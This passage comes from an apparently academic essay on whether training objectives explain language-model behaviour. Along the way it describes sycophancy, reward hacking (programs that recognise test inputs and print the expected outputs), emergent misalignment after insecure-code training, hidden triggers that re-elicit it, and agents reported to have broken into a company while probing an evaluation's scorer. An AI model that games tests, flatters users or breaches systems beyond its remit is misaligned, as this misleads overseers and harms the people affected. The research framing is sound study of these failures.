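A user may be right, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In three collections of human choices, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes by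 users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple story in which people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. The data do weaken the claim that all raters want agreement, but we can infer less from them about how sycophantic a model will become in training, because a weak preference can have a strong effect when β is small. The collections also differ enough to show that "human ratings" is not one objective, so a rational analysis has to specify whose ratings, of which conversations, and under what instructions.

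Ratings can't fully explain sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning had begun. They concluded that text prediction and imitation probably contributed. The input can also increase sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

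### When the score and the task come apart

Reward for solved tasks seems to avoid these difficulties, because flattery doesn't affect a proof checker's result. Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction. A reward learned from ratings may favour bad answers because it accurately records what the raters like, whereas a checker favours them only if someone has specified the check badly.

Bad specifications are easy to write. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. A program can pass by doing the job, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Writing the second kind of program is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

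The reweighting formula implies that reward hacking should be more common on harder tasks. Honest and cheating programs that pass earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a model cheats in one of every 1,000 answers before this training. On an easy problem it solves honestly 20 per cent of the time, cheating will account for only about 0.5 per cent of the passing answers afterwards. On a problem it solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, cheating will account for 91 per cent. A developer who checked only the easy problems would conclude that the model was honest.

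A penalty for drift does not help with this, because it treats the two kinds of program alike. In a related finding about imperfect rewards, *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty let a model earn more measured reward for the same amount of drift, but the model did no better by the standard the reward was supposed to measure.

Many tasks have no exact test, so developers use another model as the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how this can go wrong. From 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value, and used them to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the instructions that emphasised a value had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than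 those that played it down. This effect is modest, and the values were chosen because they seemed likely to cause it. Values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Training on scores would favour such behaviour, but so might training on ordinary text, where the agents could have learned to imitate hackers. It is therefore hard to attribute the behaviour to one stage of training.

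### Does the first stage dominate, or the last?

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that text prediction matters most. If so, its traces should survive later training, and o1 did remain sensitive to probability. A model should also go back to plain text prediction when its input doesn't look like a conversation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, for example, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that usually marks a user's message. The model continued the request as though it were part of a computer file, adding lines of technical metadata instead of writing a poem.

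A stronger version of this view is that post-training teaches a model almost nothing new and only draws out abilities it already has. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. One group found that language models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in text, while another found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

The opposite view is that the last stage of training dominates. On this view, changing the final rewards will alter behaviour whatever came before. The GPT-4o update fits this well, but the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found before reinforcement learning fits it less well. They argue that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, so its survival shows that either the reward did not penalise it strongly or the last stage was too weak to override the earlier ones.

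The reweighting formula supports neither view in general. Suppose one stage rewards flattery by one point with β at 1, and a later stage rewards correction by one point with β at 0.5. If each stage penalises drift from the model it started with and reaches its optimum, flattery rises from 20 to 40 per cent, then falls to 8 per cent. In the reverse order, it falls from 20 to 3 per cent, then rises to 8 per cent. The final model is the same because each stage multiplies the probabilities by its own factor. In this ideal case, a stage dominates because its rewards are large or its penalty is weak, not because it comes last. Real training stops short of the optimum, and networks can lose what they learned earlier, so the order may matter in practice.

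### Does post-training select a character?

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose a different account. A model that predicts text well has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say next. They argue that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits and aims explain most of what users see. On this account, the model still solves a prediction problem, but it now predicts how one particular character would reply.

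They treat each training example as evidence about the character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99 per cent chance of being helpful and a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. A helpful character hides a security flaw in 1 per cent of its programs, and a malicious one in 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability of malice from 1 to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. But if the user asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would usually comply, so the probability would hardly change.

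Experiments match this pattern. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. When other researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not change in this wider way. The reweighting formula predicts neither result, because it applies to each prompt separately and implies nothing about prompts the reward does not affect. To predict that a change on some prompts will spread to others, we need an assumption about what connects them, and the character provides one.

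Another group examined GPT-4o's internal activity after similar training and found a pattern that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because it connects the change to something the model had learned before post-training.

The evidence on sycophancy is less clear. Sharma and colleagues found that biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during the training of Claude 2, but they describe the overall effect of optimising for the preference model as mixed. If reinforcement learning had simply selected a more flattering character, every kind of flattery should have increased. The selected character might flatter in some ways and not in others, but that explanation would fit almost any result unless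 someone described the character before taking the measurements.

Marks and colleagues face a similar difficulty with errors that no person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. This may be true, but a theory that attributes humanlike behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to failures to portray it needs an independent way to tell the two apart.

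They also describe a result that is hard to explain on the simplest form of their view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task that the model tends to choose and a harmful one that it tends to avoid, and asked it to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. A good predictor of text should give heads and tails about the same probability, and the model did so before post-training. After post-training, in one version where heads meant the preferred task, it gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of a coin toss in the user's message.

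Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour is explained by the character it plays. They consider a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. No single character would have engagement as its aim, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the objective that determined which one appeared. In its summary of the work, Anthropic also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

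## Does the training objective determine behaviour in new situations?

A developer can know every objective used to train a model and still not know how it will behave on inputs unlike its training data. The reason is in how training calculates the loss:

average loss = Σ *p*(input) × loss on that input

Here *p*(input) is how often an input occurs in training. If an input never occurs, *p* is zero, and the network's output for it does not affect the average. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to 20 questions, and training covers only 15 of them. There are 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, ways to answer the other five, and a network that gets the 15 right has the same loss whichever way it has learned.

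The clock and pizza networks used different procedures to get the same answers. In this case the answers differ, but only on inputs outside the training distribution, so the training loss doesn't measure the difference.

Something besides the training objective must determine what a network does in new situations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues explain this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) using the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any function at all could have produced the data, no learning method does better on average than any other. A method that generalises well must therefore favour some functions over others. The functions it tends to learn from limited data are its inductive bias.

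### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a network that chooses actions) to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

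The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but appears to use them for something other than what training rewarded.

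"Go right" is only a guess about what the agent learned, since "go to the wall" would fit its behaviour just as well. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent became much better at going to the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. This was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level.

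Someone doing a careful rational analysis could have foreseen the problem, because a full description of the training environment would have shown that two rules fit it equally well. They could not have predicted which rule the agent would learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape, although nothing in the reward favoured colour.

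### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

Kepler could predict a planet's position because he had found that its orbit is an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to many problems that Kepler's geometry doesn't cover. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would learn anything like Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the right answer at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

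In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The researchers also gave a comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law from that method's answers in every sample.

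In the test on our solar system, the network did badly even though it didn't need to know the planets' masses. Requiring them might have been unfair, because a planet's mass can barely be inferred from its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses and leaves only the sun's direction and relative distance to work out.

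In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the tokens' representations gave only a rough map of space (R² of about 0.86), which makes distances hard to calculate.

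Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary coordinates instead, with some noise added in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many earlier positions it could use, and measured how well a linear readout of its activations recovered different quantities:

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
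| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The physics suggests why two positions lead to forces. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, with units chosen so that gravity accelerates it by 1, and the time step is 0.2. If it has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute this pull, whereas one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

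The network with 100 positions also made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's method was therefore the better solution by the training objective. Training did not reward the network for finding the deeper explanation, so the depth of Newton's law was no reason to expect the network to learn it. The number of available positions, which is one of the limits in Anderson's third step, determined whether the network used Kepler's method or Newton's law.

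Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks' preferred moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time. To test whether the networks relied on the state of the board, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained each network further on 100 labelled examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70. An identical transformer with no earlier training on Othello games scored 0.71. Earlier training did help the other designs, raising a simple recurrent network's score from 0.23 to 0.63.

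When the networks confused two boards, those boards tended to have the same legal next moves. This fits the objective, which is to predict the next move. The networks that Shai and colleagues studied had the same kind of objective, but they kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. The two studies used different tests, so they may not conflict. Still, a theorist who knew only the objective could have predicted either result.

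### The same answers with different instructions

The CoinRun and orbit studies changed the task after training. In inoculation prompting, researchers instead change the instructions during training and leave the model's target answers unchanged. They add an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour, train the model on answers that show it, and then remove the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to use Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When the training instructions included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. In a second experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added instruction, the model later used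 Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When the Spanish examples included the instruction, the model reliably used French.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code can give harmful answers on other subjects. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training instructions, and the model became far less likely to give such answers, though it still wrote insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't have this effect.

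Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed a visible test by cheating. When the training instructions asked for code that would work only on that test, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than it had before training.

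Tan and colleagues attribute these results to how surprising the answers are. In the one-weight model of "tea", each example pushed the forecast up in proportion to 1 − *q*, where *q* was the probability the model already gave to the right word. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, and an instruction to speak Spanish raises this to 0.9. For the first example, 1 − *q* then falls from 0.99 to 0.10. With the instruction, the model already does most of what it is being trained to do, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general.

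They tested this by first teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Inoculation prompting shows that a list of the rewarded answers doesn't determine how a model generalises. It doesn't show that identical training can lead to different behaviour, because the researchers changed the instructions, which are part of the input. In both cases, the training data didn't include the ordinary prompts that users type, so the loss didn't depend on what the model did with them. The experiments mostly used imitation, not reward, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used the method when training production models on rewards for solved tasks.

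Dubiński and colleagues also found that the unwanted behaviour can persist in situations that the usual tests don't cover. They trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they instructed it to format its answers as Python code, 22.3 per cent were. Inoculated models behaved similarly, and an instruction could trigger the behaviour merely by resembling the one used in training, even if it meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had also seen this when "You write secure code" produced harmful answers.

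*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to find such triggers. In Qwen models, an instruction was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produced activations similar to those from the training instructions. Similarity of activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning. So far the result is only a correlation, for two behaviours in one family of models.

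The misalignment that inoculation is meant to prevent also occurs less consistently than the early experiments suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that one attempt to reproduce it found consistent effects in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mainly the largest. An explanation based only on the objective and the data would have predicted the same outcome in all 12.

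### Does a network have goals of its own?

It is natural to say that the CoinRun agent "wanted" to go right. Whether trained networks have goals in any stronger sense is disputed.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the optimisation that trains a network from any optimisation the trained network performs. Training optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier doesn't optimise anything when it labels a photograph. A network could, however, run its own search, comparing options by some standard and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's standard could differ from the training objective, and the problem of making the two agree is called inner alignment.

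CoinRun is weak evidence of learned search. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it, and that they did not demonstrate it. An agent could run right and jump over whatever is in front of it without comparing any options.

Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behaviour. They compare how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid maze, an agent that went to the place where its target used to be had a probability above 99.9 per cent of being goal-directed. An agent that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 7 per cent. The method needs a prior over possible goals, which they admit is hard to define outside such simple cases. It also does not show what happens inside the network.

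Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes a different assumption, that an agent trained on reward will come to seek reward. He argues that reward is a signal that changes a network's weights, and that the resulting network need not seek it. His test is a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a "reward optimizer" would reliably choose the reward over the pizza.

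The CoinRun agent passed up the only reward in the game, but so would an agent that sought reward and wrongly expected it at the end of the level. The permeable wall gives better evidence for Turner's view. Training also used a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates peaked just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was in view, yet the component that chose the actions went through the wall. That component was therefore seeking neither the actual reward nor the reward that the critic predicted.

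Turner later added that his essay is about one family of training methods, in which the agent learns actions directly and doesn't plan with a model of the reward. Critics think this restriction is a large concession. A program designed to look ahead and pick the action with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target. The writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. This led another writer, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, to ask for proofs or experiments that would settle the question.

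Training would strengthen a habit of tampering with tests whether the model was seeking a high score or had simply learned the habit. Reward hacking therefore does not by itself show that language models seek reward, though some critics also cite it as evidence that they do. Giving a model Turner's choice between the task and the reward could distinguish these explanations. The reward would have to take a form never used in training, since otherwise the model might only be repeating what had worked.

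Turner's point is less damaging to rational analysis than it sounds, because the method only assumes that training favoured behaviour that scored well. The method becomes less reliable when the theorist uses the objective to predict what the network will do in situations where training never scored its behaviour.

### Sugar and gene copies

Evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet people want sweet food and love, and few try to maximise their number of descendants. Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to explain why substitutes for an objective are so common. A meal gives feedback within minutes, while counting descendants takes a lifetime or more. A creature with little experience may even leave more descendants by pursuing the substitute.

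In one of their experiments, an agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. In training it had collected keys more often than it had earned rewards, much as people eat more often than they have children.

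The comparison has several weaknesses as an argument about what trained networks will do. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, whereas training acts directly on the weights that produce the behaviour. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* points out that people are born with very few specific aims, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. A taste for a particular dessert therefore comes partly from a second learning process that has no counterpart in ordinary training.

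Selection also can't add a few examples to fix a mistake. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in 2 per cent of training levels, but our ancestors had no early exposure to supermarkets. The comparison does show that a process can optimise for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another. But we can't use it to estimate how often this will happen in networks or predict which substitute a network will learn.

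### A preference for simple solutions

Defenders of rational analysis can reply that the training objective was meant to be only part of the theory. If training is also biased toward simple solutions, simplicity can help predict which of several equally high-scoring networks it will produce. Wurgaft and colleagues offer a theory of this kind, based on a trade-off between loss and complexity.

Here is how a simplicity prior might apply to CoinRun, with invented numbers. Suppose that "go right" takes 10 fewer bits to describe than "go to the coin", and that each bit halves a rule's prior probability. The odds then start at 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) to 1 in favour of "go right". Levels with the coin at the end fit both rules, so any number of them would leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose that each level with the coin somewhere else halves the odds. Ten such levels would make the odds even, and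 20, or 2 per cent of a run of 1,000 levels, would make them 1,024 to 1 in favour of "go to the coin".

This account would explain why a little variety in training had such a large effect. But training on reward does not literally update odds, and one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes fits the account less well. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go there. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though training now penalised this. If evidence simply accumulated against the wrong rule, a long enough run should have removed that rule even when the region was small.

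Measuring simplicity is the harder problem. Newton's law is short when a physicist writes it down, but the transformers with long context windows didn't learn it. Fitting an ellipse was apparently easier for them. A theorist can always say afterwards that whatever a network learned must have been simple for that network, and can say the same about colour and shape in the maze. Wurgaft and colleagues made an adjustment of this kind when they applied a factor of five to code size. The result with the keys suggests that simplicity isn't the only preference, since an agent may learn a rule because it gets feedback on that rule more often.

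This defence can explain behaviour only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Wurgaft and colleagues mostly did this, but only for tiny transformers with two known candidate solutions. Nobody knows the candidate solutions for a large language model.

### What would a successful prediction look like?

Inoculation prompting provides the nearest thing to an advance prediction in larger models. Wichers and colleagues expected that an instruction would inoculate better if it strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Across a range of instructions, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated was 0.90 when the model had to avoid a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and cheating on code.

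This is useful to a developer choosing an instruction, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The method failed for the Qwen model, in which no instruction brought out any cheating before training, although some worked well in training. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The prediction was also based on measurements of the model rather than on its objective.

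Liu and colleagues came closer to making a prediction from the problem itself. The equation of motion needs only two positions, so they had a reason to try two, and their network's activations then represented forces almost exactly. They did not test whether this network would handle unfamiliar physical problems better than the ellipse-fitting network, though they say they expect it would.

A convincing test would start with training data that two rules fit equally well. Before training, the theorist would use a measure of simplicity already fixed on other tasks to predict which rule the network will learn and how many contrary examples it will take to change the result. For CoinRun, this would mean predicting that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels is enough, and naming a smaller share that is not. The theory would also have to predict the results better than the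 expectation that more varied training helps, which needs no rational analysis. It would be even more impressive if the theory predicted that a different architecture, trained on the same data and with the same reward, would learn the other rule.

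## If behaviour departs from the optimum, has the explanation failed?

In the sixth step of Anderson's method, theorists refine a rational analysis if its predictions fail. A failed prediction refutes the claim that the behaviour is optimal for a particular goal, environment and set of limits. But a theorist can then change any of these assumptions and call the same behaviour optimal. The new explanation is useful only if it also predicts something that the theorist didn't use to construct it.

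### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Some departures are easy to measure because the rules of probability restrict which answers can go together, whatever the true probabilities are. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. If she treats these as fair prices in pounds for two bets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other paying £1 if it doesn't, she will spend £1.10 on both and be certain to get back only £1.

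Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used longer rules of this kind to test GPT-4 and three other models of its time. One of the rules is

P(*A*) + P(*B* but not *A*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0

The researchers asked four models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers. All four broke the rules in the same way people do. The totals came out too high when a rule had more plus terms than minus terms, as this one does. The larger model in each family did better, but no model was fully coherent.

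Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgement. It assumes that a judge imagines a few cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior centred on one half. With eight imagined cases and a weak prior, an underlying probability of θ produces an average answer of 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities in the rule above are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the total is 0.10 when it should be zero. The same judge would pass the simplest check, because the average answers for *A* and not *A* would be 0.34 and 0.66, which sum to one.

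On this theory, the judge breaks the rules of probability by applying Bayes' rule. But a judge with no prior could do the same by misreading one imagined case in ten. Its average answer would be 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which is also 0.8θ + 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results do not distinguish the Bayesian theory from one based on noise. They prefer the Bayesian theory because of a theoretical argument that assumes exchangeability, though they say this assumption may not strictly hold for tokens. Even a system that answered 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of any inference.

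GPT-4 may also make these errors because it imitates people. It learned from text by people who make them, and log loss rewards a model for predicting that text, mistakes included. An answer can therefore break the rules of probability and still be the best prediction of the text.

Newer models pass the simplest check easily. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them and found a median discrepancy of no more than 0.02 for each. The harder part of the test concerned facts that a model had to infer. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a newspaper among them may be careful or careless. A model answers separate questions about how likely the plant is to close, how likely the newspaper is to be careful, and how likely closure would be in either case. The correct answers fit together as follows:

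0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The first product covers a careful newspaper and the second a careless one. The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had gaps more than three times as large, measured in log-odds. The gaps almost vanished for every model when the task was a plain calculation.

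Some gaps appeared or disappeared as Potash reworded the questions, but four of the seven models also had gaps that persisted, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were very small. These estimates come from only 83 comparisons per model, so the ranking is uncertain. On average, the direct answers were higher than the implied totals for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro but lower for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This counts against the idea that all the models copied one human bias, which should have pushed them in the same direction.

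### Beliefs, evidence and human judgement

Stated probabilities matter less if a model ignores them when it makes decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the outcomes of social science experiments, and a party game in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf. They asked for a probability in some questions and a decision in others, wording the same choice in different ways. For example, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. The same threshold should apply if the model is told that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm.

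Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet. The best models showed little of this shift, although it could be described as caution about risk.

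A model can be consistent and still handle evidence badly. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with a game whose best strategy can be calculated. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the unusual one. If the first press shows red, the probability that the pressed button is the unusual one rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If it shows green, the probability falls to about 0.06. The game may block some buttons in each round, and the best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the unusual one.

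This strategy wins 67.8 per cent of games. People won about 61 per cent, and the best models did about as well. To find out why players fell short, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they had gathered. The gap between this figure and the player's actual win rate measures the loss from poor inference, and the gap between it and 67.8 per cent measures the loss from poor choice of evidence. Letting models reason for longer reduced the first loss by 10.9 percentage points on average but the second by only 3.0. Several models then matched or beat people at inference, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

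An explanation that treats these models as ideal reasoners would therefore do fairly well if it covered only what they conclude from given evidence, and worse if it also covered how they look for evidence. The optimum is the same for people and models because both played the same game.

Other studies use human answers as the standard. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, 2026) collected 210 everyday inferences, such as concluding from a highway accident that traffic was worse than usual. They had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each conclusion, and asked eight reasoning models to do so 30 times each. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and their answers varied less than people's.

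These differences from people are not necessarily mistakes, because nobody knows the true probabilities. The comparison of variation is also hard to interpret, because the human ratings came from people with different experiences of traffic, whereas each set of 30 ratings came from a single model. A perfectly consistent judge would give the same rating all 30 times.

### The cost of thinking

People might fall short of the ideal because reaching it would take too long. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that Anderson's minimal assumptions about limits leave out too much, since many of the problems people face can't be solved exactly with any realistic amount of computation. They adopt bounded optimality, a standard from AI research that a program meets if no other program that could run on the same hardware would do better. At least one program can therefore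 always meet this standard, whereas perfect rationality may be impossible on that hardware.

Including the cost of computation also brings the theory closer to the algorithmic level. Someone who asks only for the best answer need not mention a procedure, but someone who asks for the best use of limited time has to compare procedures. The decision to continue depends on

value of further thinking = expected gain − cost

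Suppose a correct answer scores 100 points, a wrong one scores 0, and each stretch of reasoning loses the model 3 points. The model is right 80 per cent of the time without reasoning, 90 per cent after one stretch and 92 per cent after two. Its expected score is therefore 80 with no reasoning, 87 after one stretch and 86 after two. It should stop after one stretch, even though a second would make it more accurate.

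De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built this trade-off into training. They had two small Llama models write four chains of reasoning for each question. They rewarded each chain for how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for every token, then trained the models on the chains with above-average rewards. They compared this method with STaR, an earlier one that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer.

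| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | With a charge for tokens | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | With a charge for tokens | 63.5% | 146 |

The models wrote 23 and 32 per cent less, and the gains in accuracy are within the margins of error. The gap in reasoning length between hard and easy questions also grew, so the models had learned something about when to reason at length, as well as to write less.

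This experiment shows that a model can learn to use tokens sparingly when training penalises their use, but it doesn't show that other models do the same. De Sabbata and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to put it on a similar scale to the gains. In people, the pressure to limit thinking comes from having a body and limited time, whereas in a network it comes from the architecture and any penalty that developers include in training. If training rewarded only correct answers, we have no independent reason to say that a model stopped early to save effort.

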